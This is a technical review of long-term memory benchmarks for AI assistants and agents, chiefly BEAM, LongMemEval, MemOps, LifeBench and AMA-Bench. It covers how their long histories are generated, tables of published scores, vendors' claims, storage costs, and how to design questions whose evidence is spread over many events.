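### How BEAM builds conversations of up to 10 million tokens

The BEAM benchmark, from *Beyond a Million Tokens* (ICLR 2026), extends to histories too long for a model to read in full. Of its 100 conversations, 20 have about 128,000 tokens (labeled 100K in the results), 35 have 500,000, 35 have a million and 10 have 10 million. They cover 19 domains, including coding, mathematics, health and travel. Each follows one user through a continuous story, without the unrelated filler used in LongMemEval.

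The process starts with a seed containing a topic, a user profile, a graph of the user's relationships and a timeline. From this, Llama 3.3 70B writes a plan divided into dated stages, each with a list of events. GPT-4.1 then adds three events to every stage to support questions about contradictions, updated facts and standing instructions.

Llama 3.3 turns the events into user messages, a few at a time to limit repetition. Two models then play the user and the assistant. One module checks whether the assistant's message contains a question the user should answer, and another checks whether a follow-up question from the user would be natural. Each kind of exchange lasts at most two rounds.

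One plan is too small to fill 10 million tokens, so the longest conversations use ten linked plans. In some, the plans cover successive events in the user's life, such as a trip and then a job search. In others, they divide one long story into parts, such as preparing for a trip, taking it and looking back on it. The model writing each plan receives summaries of the earlier plans and outlines of the later ones, which helps keep details such as travel dates consistent.

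GPT-4.1-mini selects events from the plan, looks up the messages where they appear, and drafts a question, an answer and references to those messages. Human annotators keep two valid questions for each of ten abilities, or 20 per conversation.

Annotators also break each ideal answer into criteria. A judge gives 0, 0.5 or 1 for each criterion, and the question's score is the average. Event-ordering questions instead use Kendall's tau-b, which measures how well two orderings agree.

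The table gives Llama-4-Maverick's score on each of the ten abilities with LIGHT, the BEAM team's memory system. LIGHT combines retrieved passages, the most recent turns and a running set of notes.

| Ability | What the system must do | 100K | 10M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention | Decline to answer when the evidence is missing | 60.0% | 45.0% |
| Contradiction resolution | Notice that two distant statements conflict | 3.1% | 0.0% |
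| Event ordering | Reconstruct the order of developments | 16.6% | 17.6% |
| Information extraction | Recall a name or detail | 51.8% | 30.0% |
| Instruction following | Keep to a rule the user set much earlier | 41.2% | 50.0% |
| Knowledge update | Use the latest version of a fact | 45.0% | 32.5% |
| Multi-hop reasoning | Combine separate passages | 35.3% | 12.5% |
| Preference following | Adapt the answer to the user's tastes | 62.5% | 48.3% |
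| Summarization | Condense a long stretch of conversation | 23.8% | 27.7% |
| Temporal reasoning | Work out dates and intervals | 18.7% | 2.5% |

Apart from contradiction resolution, which scored close to zero at both lengths, multi-hop and temporal reasoning had the largest relative drops in score. Some scores rose, partly because the two lengths use different conversations and questions. The 10-million-token set has only ten conversations, with 20 questions per ability, so one fully correct answer is worth five points.

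The conversations are too long for people to check in full, so annotators judged the quality of each one from 75 turns at the beginning, middle and end, plus several random turns. The 10-million-token conversations average 7,757 turns, so the annotators read about 1% of each. They gave these conversations an average of 5 out of 5 for complexity and depth.

Markovic (2026), whose company makes the cognee memory system, later reported in *cognee on BEAM* that fewer than 1% of turns in the full text contained random strings, nonsense or leaked fragments of the plans. Markovic also reported mistakes in the references from answers to source messages.

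### Scores by length in the original study

The BEAM paper compares three setups. The plain model read as much of the conversation as it could, retrieval supplied the five best-matching pairs of user and assistant turns, and LIGHT added notes and recent turns.

| Model | Setup | 100K | 500K | 1M | 10M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Maverick | Plain | 24.0% | 28.3% | 25.9% | 10.4% |
| | Retrieval | 32.3% | 33.0% | 30.7% | 24.9% |
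| | LIGHT | 35.8% | 35.9% | 33.6% | 26.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Plain | 28.0% | 20.0% | 19.3% | 13.3% |
| | Retrieval | 26.9% | 29.1% | 28.5% | 21.1% |
| | LIGHT | 31.1% | 31.6% | 30.9% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Plain | 24.2% | 25.7% | 19.9% | 12.2% |
| | Retrieval | 28.0% | 26.7% | 27.1% | 21.6% |
| | LIGHT | 29.4% | 29.2% | 28.4% | 19.2% |

GPT-4.1-nano, the fourth model, fell from 23.9% to 10.9% on its own and from 30.9% to 21.8% with retrieval.

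With retrieval, scores hardly changed between 100,000 and a million tokens, then dropped by roughly six to eight points at 10 million. The scores without retrieval at 10 million tokens are hard to interpret because the models saw only the latest part of each conversation. Gemini's 12.2% averages 75% on abstention with about 5% on the other nine abilities, which suggests that it often declined to answer because the evidence had been cut off.

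The team also removed parts of LIGHT to measure how much each contributed. Removing retrieval made no difference at 100,000 tokens, because the notes alone were enough, but lowered the score by 8.5% at 10 million. This is the study's best argument for extreme length, since the 100,000-token version barely tests LIGHT's ability to search a large store.

### Vendors' scores on BEAM

In 2026, several companies published much higher BEAM scores for their own memory systems. Vectorize's *Hindsight Is #1 on BEAM* (April) reported results for Hindsight. past.dev's *Long-term memory API for AI agents* (October) listed the company's scores alongside those of competitors. Mem0's *State of AI Agent Memory 2026* covered the two longest versions of BEAM.

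| System | Reported by | 100K | 500K | 1M | 10M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIGHT with Llama-4-Maverick | BEAM team | 35.8% | 35.9% | 33.6% | 26.6% |
| past.dev | Vendor | 92.1% | 89.6% | 90.7% | 85.0% |
| cognee | Vendor | 79%, one conversation | – | – | 67%, one conversation |
| Exabase M-1 | Vendor | 76.9% | – | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| Hindsight | Vendor | 73.4% | 71.1% | 73.9% | 64.1% |
| Honcho | Vendor | 63.0% | 64.9% | 63.1% | 40.6% |
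| Mem0 | Vendor | – | – | 64.1% | 48.6% |

These runs used different answering models, prompts and judges, as past.dev acknowledges, so their scores are not a ranking, and the gap between them and the original scores doesn't measure progress in memory systems alone. Yadav gave Qwen 3.8 27B up to 24,000 tokens chosen by ordinary embedding search, which ranks passages by similarity of meaning. This scored 70.6% on a sample of 300 questions from the million-token version, and MemStrata scored 73.8%. The original retrieval runs scored at most 30.7% at that length, using older models and only five pairs of turns. Much of the rise since then probably comes from stronger answering models and more retrieved text.

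Tuning also contributed. Markovic wrote separate prompts for each question type, because BEAM's marking criteria reward answer formats that the questions don't mention. The cognee team then adjusted retrieval settings on the same 10-million-token conversation it used for the reported score. Markovic says this tuning went further than the team would have liked.

A small change in grading can shift the overall score. *Wontopos Tablet 2* (2026) found that grading event-ordering questions by the average criterion score instead of Kendall's tau-b raised the overall score by about four points. *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (2026) found that BEAM's released judging code omits the question from the judge's prompt, although the prompt printed in the BEAM paper includes it.

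### What a small drop from 100K to 10M implies

The past.dev score falls by seven points as the history becomes about 80 times longer, and Hindsight and Exabase M-1 each lose about nine. If the figures are roughly right, a good index can find the evidence for most of these questions in a very large store, and the extra length makes them only moderately harder.

The way BEAM's questions were written helps explain this. For the longest conversations, GPT-4.1-mini worked through the ten plans a few at a time, so the evidence for each question comes from a limited part of the story. A question about a 10-million-token conversation may therefore not need facts from throughout it, in which case most of the added text is just more material to exclude.

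A small drop in score can still matter to users, because the share of credit that past.dev misses nearly doubles, from 8% to 15%. The size of the drop is also uncertain. With 200 questions at 10 million tokens, a score of 85% would have a margin of error of about five points either way if the questions were independent. The actual margin is probably wider, because each conversation supplies 20 of the questions.

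Hindsight scored 2.8 points higher at a million tokens than at 500,000. The two versions of the benchmark use different conversations, and with 700 questions in each, a gap of this size could easily be chance. It is therefore weak support for Vectorize's conclusion that its architecture is working as intended.

Extreme length separates some systems more clearly. Hindsight led Honcho by 10 points at 100,000 tokens and by 23 at 10 million. But ordinary retrieval also helped at 10 million tokens, where it more than doubled Llama-4-Maverick's score without retrieval. The BEAM paper also notes that one model, Llama 4 Scout, already has a context window of that size, though the BEAM team lacked the computing power to test it. Vectorize therefore goes too far in claiming that only a real memory architecture can work at that length.

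### LongMemEval at 115,000 and 1.5 million tokens

LongMemEval isolates the effect of length better than BEAM because its two versions use the same 500 questions and evidence. Yadav ran MemStrata on both with the same answering model and a limit of 24,000 retrieved tokens. The score fell from 92.6% to 85.4%.

| Question type | Questions | Correct at 115,000 | Correct at 1.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
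| Facts from the user | 70 | 66 | 67 |
| Facts from the assistant | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Preferences | 30 | 26 | 21 |
| Multi-session | 133 | 117 | 102 |
| Knowledge updates | 78 | 74 | 71 |
| Temporal reasoning | 133 | 124 | 110 |

Adding more than a million tokens of filler had no visible effect on questions about a single stated fact. Multi-session and temporal questions accounted for 29 of the 36 correct answers lost overall. These questions often require information from several sessions, and missing one session can make the answer wrong. Yadav repeated some runs without changes, and only 1.5% to 2.3% of the marks differed, so random variation is unlikely to explain the overall drop.

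This result comes from one vendor, which tested on questions it had used during development. It still fits the ConvoMem finding that evidence count and history length interact. Experiments that add filler in several controlled steps can test this interaction more directly.

A longer history doesn't always lower the score, because the score also depends on how the model reads the history. In Wu and colleagues' 2024 tests, GPT-4o scored 64.0% on LongMemEval-S when it read the whole history and took notes before answering. It scored 72.0% on LongMemEval-M, where the history is 13 times longer, when it read just ten rounds retrieved by their best setup.

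### What each length costs

With a memory system, the user pays once to process the history and then a smaller amount for each question. With a full-context model, the user pays for the whole history with every question, but providers discount *cached* text, which they have recently processed and kept ready. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit compared Mem0 with GPT-5-mini, using a 90% discount on cached input.

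| History tokens | Mem0, storing the history once | Full context, first question | Full context, each later question | Questions before Mem0 is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | $0.013 | $0.009 | $0.002 | 13 |
| 100,000 | $0.043 | $0.026 | $0.004 | 10 |
| 200,000 | $0.086 | $0.051 | $0.006 | 9 |
| 500,000 | $0.215 | $0.126 | $0.014 | 9 |

Each Mem0 answer costs another $0.0013, so which approach is cheaper depends more on the number of questions per history than on the history's length. Full context costs less with one question per history, as in LongMemEval, while Mem0 costs less with 20, as in BEAM.

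The comparison favours Mem0 because Mem0 retrieves only about 1,000 tokens per question, which lowers its accuracy. MemStrata needs about 23,000 tokens to match the full-context score. After the first question, a cached history of 109,000 tokens costs about as much as 11,000 uncached tokens, so rereading it would be cheaper than sending MemStrata's selection. At these prices, a selection of 24,000 tokens is cheaper only when the history exceeds about 240,000 tokens. But caching requires the questions to arrive close together, which is easier to arrange in a benchmark than in daily use.

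The estimates below apply Mem0's rate of about $0.43 per million tokens to storing all the histories in each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Tokens to store | Questions | Storage cost | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval-S | 57.5 million | 500 | $25 | $0.05 |
| LongMemEval-M | 750 million | 500 | $320 | $0.65 |
| BEAM, 100K | 2.6 million | 400 | $1 | $0.003 |
| BEAM, 1M | 35 million | 700 | $15 | $0.02 |
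| BEAM, 10M | 100 million | 200 | $43 | $0.22 |

LongMemEval-M costs more to store than BEAM's longest version because each question has its own history. Mem0 extracts facts with a very cheap model, so a system that uses a larger model, or calls it after every turn, could cost many times more than Mem0. A designer can cut these costs by asking more questions about each history, but the questions then give less independent evidence because they share the same material.

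### Choosing lengths from the claim

The right length depends on what the benchmark's results are supposed to show.

| Claim to test | Length | Comparison needed |
|---|---|---|
| A model can use a long history that it reads in full | Within the model's window | The same questions with only the evidence |
| A memory system saves money without losing accuracy | Within the window | Full context, with a realistic number of questions per history |
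| A system can search more material than the model can read | Well beyond the window | Ordinary retrieval with the same answering model |
| Accuracy holds up as the history grows | At least three lengths, on both sides of the window limit | The same questions and evidence at every length |

BEAM's shortest version can serve the first purpose without any memory system. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a report on a model designed to run on users' devices, does this by placing each conversation in the context window and allowing no tools.

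A designer can then set the lengths in five steps:

1. Estimate how much history the intended users produce. Pakhomov and colleagues put an hour of chat a day for four weeks at about 100,000 tokens, which makes 10 million tokens nearly eight years of use. Vectorize equates 10 million tokens with roughly a year of daily conversations with an agent. Real logs are the best way to settle such a large difference.
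2. Build a moderate version first, check its answer key, and run the full-context baseline. If the baseline scores about as well as the model does with only the evidence, this version can still test cost but can no longer show that a memory system improves accuracy.
3. Decide whether more length or more evidence would make the test harder in the way the claim requires. For a claim about combining many events, questions that need six facts at 100,000 tokens may be more useful than single-fact questions at 10 million.
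4. Extend the history while keeping the questions and evidence unchanged. Choose at least one length beyond the answering model's window, and check that the added material doesn't contradict the answers.
5. Calculate the cost of storing and querying each length, then set the number of questions. A drop of seven points is hard to measure with 200 questions if each length uses different ones. Asking the same questions at every length makes a drop of that size easier to detect.

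One history length is enough when the claim concerns a single product whose histories have a known size. Designers should test several lengths when the claim is about how performance changes as histories grow, when users' histories vary widely, or when the ranking of the systems might change with length. They should report each length's scores separately, with the evidence count and evidence density, because an average over histories of 100,000 and 10 million tokens would hide the change in performance that the longer version was built to measure.

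## Building the timeline and the material around the evidence

After choosing how long a history will be, a designer needs material to fill it. LongMemEval inserts its evidence into unrelated chats, while LoCoMo and BEAM generate one coherent story per history. Other teams simulate a person's daily life or record AI agents at work.

| Method | What it makes easy | What it makes hard |
|---|---|---|
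| Insert evidence into unrelated chats | Changing the length while the questions and evidence stay the same | Keeping the evidence from standing out |
| Generate one coherent story | Surrounding the evidence with related events | Keeping facts consistent, and finding every passage that supports an answer |
| Simulate daily life | Producing routines, connected events and several kinds of record | Making the events realistic, and checking millions of tokens |
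| Record agents at work | Getting realistic tool output, including failed attempts | Controlling the length, and writing questions from logs alone |

A designer who inserts evidence knows where almost every supporting passage is. Characters in a story repeat themselves, which is how unmarked evidence got into LoCoMo.

### When the evidence stands out

Inserted evidence can leave a *seam*, a detectable difference in topic or style between the evidence and the filler. A system can use the seam to find the evidence more easily than it could in a real user's history.

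Embedding search works better when the evidence and the filler are about different topics. If a history contains hundreds of chats about programming and one about commuting, the commuting chat will rank near the top for a question about the commute. Another million tokens about programming would hardly change its rank. This may be one reason that the extra filler in LongMemEval-M had no visible effect on MemStrata's answers about single stated facts.

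If the filler differs in style from the evidence, a system can tell them apart before it receives the question. Half of LongMemEval's filler comes from ShareGPT and UltraChat, where users mostly ask for help and seldom describe their lives. A memory system that stores only personal facts would discard much of this filler. Pakhomov and colleagues call the borrowed filler a critical flaw, but their criticism applies only to that half, and they did not measure whether any system benefits from it.

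Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed *MemLens*, a benchmark of 789 questions about conversations that include images, so that the evidence would be hard to distinguish from the text around it. The same pipeline generates the evidence sessions and the related sessions around them, and the simulated user mentions each fact only in passing, as in LongMemEval. To test the design, they trained a classifier to separate the evidence from the surrounding text, and it did only slightly better than chance.

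MemLens still uses some text-only chats from ShareGPT and UltraChat to keep the ratio of text to images constant, so that a cluster of images doesn't reveal where the evidence is. The classifier result may not cover these chats, so a designer who repeats the check should compare the evidence with each kind of filler separately.

A system trained or tuned on some of the histories could also learn to ignore filler sessions that keep reappearing. *VoxMem* (2026), a benchmark of spoken conversations, limits this risk by using each filler session at most 24 times within a question subtype.

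### Distractors and MemOps

A *distractor* resembles the evidence but does not support the right answer. Unlike filler, which gives the system more to search through, distractors make it harder to choose among the results. *VoxMem* therefore selects distractor sessions that match the question's search terms, and uses each group of them at most twice per subtype. Qing and colleagues surround UTILMEM's evidence with generated sessions on closely related matters, then add sessions from the benchmark's other four subject areas.

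*MemOps* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds distractors around changes to memory. It covers four basic operations: remembering a fact, forgetting it on request, updating it, and inferring something from several clues. A fifth category combines several operations in sequence. Each of the 403 evidence conversations has three segments of eight turns, and the answer key quotes the user messages that trigger each operation.

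The distractors resemble memory operations but are *state-neutral*, meaning they don't change what the system should remember. For example, after a user corrects the ZIP code of their home address, a later message might give a friend's new ZIP code. A system that stores the friend's ZIP code as the user's has mistaken the message for another correction.

Models answered the same 2,006 questions in two settings. In the adjacent setting, they read only the evidence conversation, which averages about 2,600 tokens. In the long setting, the team inserted the three segments into unrelated UltraChat conversations and added an average of 5.7 distractors, for a total of about 61,000 tokens. The table gives the average accuracy of the seven models that read the whole text.

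| What the question tests | Adjacent | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the messages that changed the memory | 81% | 57% |
| Matching a change to the right person or thing | 89% | 85% |
| Working out the state after a change | 88% | 83% |
| Choosing among similar candidates | 96% | 96% |
| Using the current state in a task | 82% | 79% |
| Reconstructing a series of changes | 86% | 40% |
| All questions | 87% | 78% |

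Choosing among similar candidates was only slightly harder in the long setting, probably because the question lists the alternatives. Reconstructing a series of changes was much harder, since the model has to find every change, exclude the look-alikes and put the real changes in order. A benchmark that tests distractors only through multiple-choice questions could therefore miss most of their effect.

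The experiment doesn't show how much of the drop comes from the distractors, because the long setting also adds filler and spreads out the evidence, and Hao and colleagues did not test these changes separately. To isolate the distractors' effect, a designer would need a version of the same length with ordinary filler in their place. Inserting segments into unrelated conversations creates abrupt changes of topic, which may make parts of the task easier than in a real history.

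With the same answering model, a retrieval system that fetched whole sessions scored 84.5%, while one that fetched single turns scored 61.8%. Surrounding turns often show whether a message changes a fact or only mentions it. MemOS, a memory system that keeps long passages close to the original, scored 78.5%, compared with 54.3% for Mem0, which stores short extracted facts. Zhiyu Li co-wrote both MemOps and MemOS, so this comparison is not independent.

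### Simulating a year of daily life

A benchmark can simulate a person's life and place the evidence among other events from that life. An early example is *TimelineQA* (Tan, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023), which uses templates to generate records of imaginary people's lives, from births and marriages to meals and runs. Designers can vary the size of a record and whether it includes minor events as well as major ones.

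*LifeBench* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the templates with language models and simulates one year for each of ten people. Each simulation starts with a persona based on anonymized survey data, a social circle of about 20 to 30 people, and real places from a map service. DeepSeek-R1 then chooses up to ten plots from a list of about 50, covering areas such as work, health and family, and arranges them into an outline of the year.

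The model builds an *event tree* from the outline. It first generates the top level month by month, as long events such as a weight-loss plan. It then divides each event into smaller ones until every branch ends in an event shorter than a day, such as a single training session. A further pass, two weeks at a time, adds routines and adjusts events to the weather or the person's mood.

Two agents then turn the tree into daily activities:

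1. The *subjective agent* plays the person. It proposes a plan for the day based on the scheduled events, the person's habits and mood, summaries of recent months, detailed records of the past week, and the three most relevant earlier activities.
2. The *objective agent* checks the plan for clashes, travel times and closed venues. It also adds outside events that the person did not plan.
3. The subjective agent revises the plan.

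The memory system receives records from the person's phone rather than the activities themselves. For each activity, a model estimates how likely it is to leave a text message, photo, calendar entry or other trace, and the pipeline generates records accordingly, so some activities leave no trace. The pipeline also adds advertisements, device notifications and unrelated conversations as noise.

Simulating one year in sequence took 58 hours, so the team generated many two-week periods in parallel, which cut the time to eight hours. These periods share the planned events, but a detail improvised in one can't influence the next, so long chains of consequences have to come from the original plan.

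Each simulated year averages 5,149 events, or about 14 a day, and produces 8,046 phone and health records. That is 22 records a day, although the paper's text gives 24. The most common records are push notifications, text messages, photos and calls. A person's history totals 3.66 million tokens, or roughly 10,000 a day.

The benchmark asks 2,003 questions in five categories:

| Category | Questions | What the system must do |
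|---|---|---|
| Information extraction | 718 | Find one recorded fact |
| Multi-hop reasoning | 597 | Combine several records |
| Nondeclarative memory | 429 | Infer habits, skills, emotions or preferences |
| Temporal reasoning and updates | 229 | Follow how something changed |
| Unanswerable | 30 | Recognise that the records hold no answer |

Because the pipeline writes questions during the simulation, it can link each one to the records that support it. When those records are insufficient, it generates more. The added records make the questions answerable but could stand out from the rest, since records written to answer a question may be more explicit.

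### What the LifeBench scores show

MemOS had the best score, 55.2%. Hindsight scored 41.0%, compared with around 90% on LoCoMo and LongMemEval. MemU scored much lower than both systems. All three used GPT-5.1-Mini as the answering model. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the older benchmarks are too simple for current memory systems.

Hindsight's large drop supports this, but some of the lost points may come from the test itself. The comparison has no oracle-evidence condition, where the model gets exactly the records it needs, so it is unclear how many questions GPT-5.1-Mini could answer with perfect retrieval. Some reference answers are also more specific than the questions require. One question asks where a man mainly worked in January, and the reference answer gives a company's name and street address in Changsha. MemU answered that he worked mainly at the company office in Changsha,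 and remotely during holidays and business trips. Cheng and colleagues count this as a reasoning error.

The simulated lives are plausible but imperfect. Human reviewers accepted at least 96% of the activities and phone records they checked, but in automatic checks, 83% of references to people matched the persona's social circle, 83% of places could be verified on a map, and 75% of trips had realistic durations. The dataset represents only Chinese adults with mobile phones.

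### What event density adds to length

Event density affects difficulty separately from length because a system has to tell similar events apart. A person who goes to the gym three times a week has about 150 similar sessions in a year. A system asked about the session after a particular dinner has to use dates and order, since all 150 match the word "gym". Making each record longer, or adding unrelated chats, would increase the token count without creating this problem.

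One of Hindsight's errors in LifeBench shows how this happens. The question was what the user had arranged on the day before paying certain annual expenses in August. Hindsight found the payment but missed the previous day's events, because its search also returned financial records from the rest of the year. After finding the payment, it needed to search by date, because similarity alone could not find those events.

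Dense timelines also allow questions about habits. A system can infer someone's usual gym routine only from a record of many visits, including some that break the pattern. Cheng and colleagues contrast LifeBench with Mem-PAL, an earlier dataset with about 2.5 logs or chats a day.

A designer should report how many events of the same kind, or involving the same people, surround each piece of evidence, as well as the number of events per day, because a high daily count can consist mostly of unrelated events. LongMemEval-M, for example, has about 16 sessions a day, slightly more than LifeBench's 14 events, but most of those sessions are unrelated to one another.

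LifeBench doesn't measure the effect of density, since all its histories are about equally dense. A direct test would keep the token count, questions and evidence the same while replacing filler with related events from the same person's life.

### Recording agents at work

Recorded agent runs differ from chats in content. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *AMA-Bench* that an agent's log is full of tables, code and structured data, that each action affects what comes next, and that little of the text is redundant. A memory system designed to condense small talk can easily drop a value that the agent needs later.

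AMA-Bench has a recorded part and a synthetic part. The recorded part covers web browsing, software engineering, database queries, games, simulated household tasks and open-ended tool use. Its 208 runs average 57,000 tokens, and experts wrote 12 questions for each, giving 2,496 in total. The experts could see only the log of each run, so they had to choose questions whose answers were stated or clearly implied in it.

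To complement the more realistic recorded runs, the team used two simple game environments, TextWorld and BabyAI, to generate synthetic runs that it could control. A program has access to the complete state of the game at every step, so it can write questions, calculate the answers and identify the smallest set of turns that contains the evidence. Designers can lengthen a run by enlarging the map, adding steps to the task, making the agent less efficient or making the environment's descriptions more detailed.

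GPT-5.2 answered 72.3% of the questions correctly. In many task areas, existing memory systems did worse than the same model reading the log directly. The team's system, AMA-Agent, records causal links between steps and combines graph search with keyword search. It scored 57.2%, about 11 points above the strongest earlier memory system.

Scores reported for AMA-Bench may not cover the same questions. In *Forget Freely, Grep Later* (2026), one test uses all 208 runs and asks the 12 questions about each run in a single session. Another streams only the 189 runs of up to 128,000 tokens, which leaves 2,268 questions, and asks each question on a fresh copy of the final memory.

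### Dense tool output and fragmented dialogue

In AMA-Bench's recorded runs, the amount of tool output depends on the task. *AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) controls that amount with a puzzle where an agent must identify a hidden Pokémon. The agent searches by attributes such as type, makes a guess, and is told which attributes match. A rule-based simulation generates these runs at lengths from 32,000 to 4 million tokens, with 800 questions per length. Another version replaces all names with codes so that a model can't rely on facts from its training.

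Each puzzle comes in two formats. In the concise format, the search tool returns only the Pokémon that match every requested attribute. In the verbose format, it returns a full list for each attribute, and the agent has to find the overlap. At the same total length, a concise history has hundreds of short rounds, while a verbose one has fewer rounds with long blocks of tool output.

Fang and colleagues explain the results with a measure called *adequate context length*, the number of tokens a model must go through to find and assemble the evidence for one question. They calculate it from the history alone, so it doesn't depend on any model's answers. The table gives GPT-4.1's accuracy on histories of 128,000 tokens.

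| Format | Question about | Adequate context length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbose | Feedback on guesses | 536 | 68.2% |
| Concise | Feedback on guesses | 2,044 | 47.3% |
| Concise | Tool output | 3,041 | 36.0% |
| Verbose | Tool output | 11,440 | 25.3% |

Dense tool output was harder than fragmented dialogue only when the answer was in the tool output. On questions about feedback, the model scored about 21 points higher with dense output, because it could ignore the long lists and had fewer rounds to follow. The abstract's statement that dense output is a greater challenge than fragmentation omits the result for feedback questions.

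Across all four rows, accuracy falls as adequate context length rises, but the questions also differ. Finding duplicates in a tool's output is a different task from counting how often a certain kind of feedback appeared, so the results don't prove that adequate context length explains the drop in accuracy.

Adequate context length is useful alongside evidence density, which counts only the evidence, because it also counts the irrelevant text that the model has to read to reach that evidence. In a 128,000-token history, adequate context length is 0.4% of the text for feedback questions in the verbose format and 9% for tool-output questions. Reporting only the size of the evidence would hide the difference between a value in a short reply and the same value inside a long table.

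### Retrieval and coding agents in LongMemEval-V2

*LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a memory system can learn how a workplace operates from many earlier runs. The researchers recorded 1,540 runs in which web agents attempted tasks on shopping sites, a forum and ServiceNow, a platform for office work. About half of the runs succeeded, but many questions can be answered only from a failed run.

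The 451 questions cover what an experienced colleague would know about the site: how pages look, what an action changes, how to complete common tasks, which problems recur, and which assumptions are wrong. Without the history, the best model answered 14.1% of the answerable questions. The small version has 100 runs and about 25 million tokens, and the medium version has roughly 500 runs and 115 million tokens.

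A question needs evidence from 1.4 runs on average, but *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) measured a median of 103,886 tokens per run in the small version. It therefore divided the runs into page visits, with a median of 7,261 tokens, before testing which memories were useful. Counting evidence by run can make a question look easier than it is, because the system may have to combine many moments within the same run.

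Each memory system receives the runs in order and then returns up to 200,000 tokens for each question. Qwen3.5-9B writes every answer. The table compares three retrieval methods with two coding agents, which search the runs as files.

| Method | Small | Medium | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval of short excerpts | 42.8% | 38.1% | 0.1 |
| Retrieval of excerpts and notes | 51.0% | 45.9% | 0.2–0.3 |
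| AgentRunbook-R, retrieval from excerpts, events and notes | 58.6% | 57.0% | 26–27 |
| Codex, a general coding agent | 69.9% | 68.7% | 177–186 |
| AgentRunbook-C, a coding agent with added instructions and search tools | 74.9% | 70.1% | 108–140 |

The coding agents were more accurate but much slower. Some of their advantage probably comes from a stronger model, since GPT-5.4-mini controlled both, while Qwen3.5-9B controlled retrieval in AgentRunbook-R. The comparison between Codex and AgentRunbook-C is cleaner because both used GPT-5.4-mini at the same reasoning setting. The added instructions and tools raised accuracy by five points in the small version and reduced the time per question in both versions.

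Making the history more than four times longer lowered scores by at most about five points, while the best and worst methods differed by more than 30 points. Much of the difficulty lies within the relevant runs. Qwen3.5-9B scored 59.6% on answerable questions when it received only the runs with the answers, and 82.5% when it received short excerpts around the evidence and notes on each run.

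## Writing questions whose evidence is scattered over many events

To answer how often a user went to the gym in June, a system has to find every visit in the history. If there were eight visits and it finds only seven, its answer is wrong. The question therefore tests whether the system keeps searching until it has found everything, which a question about a single fact, such as how long the user's commute takes, cannot test.

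### Why a complete set is hard to retrieve

Suppose a memory system retrieves each relevant passage with probability p, independently of the others. If a question needs n passages, the chance of retrieving all of them is pⁿ. If p is 0.9, that chance falls from 73% for three passages to 43% for eight.

| Passages needed | Chance of finding all, if p = 0.9 | p required for a 90% chance of finding all | Highest possible recall if the system returns five passages |
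|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90.0% | 100% |
| 3 | 73% | 96.5% | 100% |
| 8 | 43% | 98.7% | 63% |
| 17 | 17% | 99.4% | 29% |
| 28 | 5% | 99.6% | 18% |

A system is more likely to find the complete set than pⁿ implies when it finds or misses similar passages together. If it always found all eight gym visits or none, it would find all eight 90% of the time. The formula fits better when the user describes each visit differently, for example as "leg day", a spin class or "finally using my membership".

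The last column shows a separate problem. Many systems return a fixed number of passages, and the retrieval runs in the BEAM study returned five pairs of turns. If a question needs eight passages, a system that returns five cannot retrieve them all, however good its search is. Returning more passages raises the limit but also brings in more distractors. A system can instead search several times, or keep a running count of gym visits as it stores each session. The count can then be read in a single lookup, but the system must have started counting before the user asked.

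### Most benchmark questions need one or two sessions

LoCoMo and LongMemEval, the two most widely used benchmarks, have few questions whose evidence is scattered over many sessions. In *From Recall to Forgetting*, Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026) found that 94% of LoCoMo's questions and 85% of LongMemEval's need evidence from at most two sessions. They compared several benchmarks with their own, Memora, which simulates up to three months of conversations.

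| Benchmark | Average sessions per question | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| PerLTQA | 1.0 | 1 |
| LoCoMo | 1.3 | 15 |
| PersonaMem | 1.3 | 3 |
| LongMemEval | 1.9 | 6 |
| MemDaily | 3.3 | 8 |
| Memora, one week | 5.3 | 26 |
| Memora, one month | 17.3 | 99 |
| Memora, three months | 28.4 | 309 |

A system that finds 90% of the relevant passages would find all the evidence for most LoCoMo questions, but for only about one in twenty questions that need 28 passages. A high LoCoMo score is therefore weak evidence that a system can gather many events. About 75 of the 500 questions in LongMemEval, another older benchmark, do need three or more sessions, so researchers could report a separate score for them.

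### Five types of question and their answer keys

Questions about many events differ in what the answer key has to contain and in how much one missing event matters.

| Type | Example | What the answer key needs | Effect of one missing event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | How many times did I go to the gym in June? | Every qualifying event, and a rule for what qualifies | The count is wrong |
| Ordering | In what order did I visit these four cities? | The date of each event, and a rule for ties | The order is incomplete |
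| Comparing | Did I spend more on groceries in May or June? | A complete set for each side, under the same rule | The answer changes only if the totals are close |
| Summarising a trend | How has my running changed this year? | Dated values, and the points a good summary must include | Usually small, unless the event is a turning point |
| Inferring a habit | What time do I usually go to the gym? | The typical events, the exceptions, and a cut-off for "usually" | Usually small |

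A question about the same eight gym visits can therefore be hard or easy, depending on how many of them the answer requires. If a system finds each visit independently with probability 0.9, it finds all eight, the number needed for a correct count, 43% of the time. It finds at least five, which may be enough to identify the usual time, 99.5% of the time. Benchmarks should report how many events the answer requires as well as how many relevant events the history contains.

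Questions about trends and habits can also become matters of opinion. Qing and colleagues told the model that wrote UTILMEM's questions to avoid anything the conversations do not state. Their example of a bad question is which mistakes a student kept making. Nothing in the chats is labelled as a mistake, so the same model could guess differently on each run. A designer can avoid this by asking for something countable, such as the assignments on which the student asked for help more than once.

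### Showing that no event is missing

An annotator only has to check that the evidence supports the answer to a single-fact question, but for a counting question they also have to show that no other event in the history qualifies, which in principle means checking the whole history.

Designers who generate a history from a list of events know how many events it should contain, but the generated text may include extra ones. In one of Memora's examples, a user with a weekly grocery budget of $100 reports spending $45.50 and then $30.25, so the correct answer is that $24.25 remains. If the model writing another session makes the user mention buying $12 of vegetables that week, the answer key is wrong.

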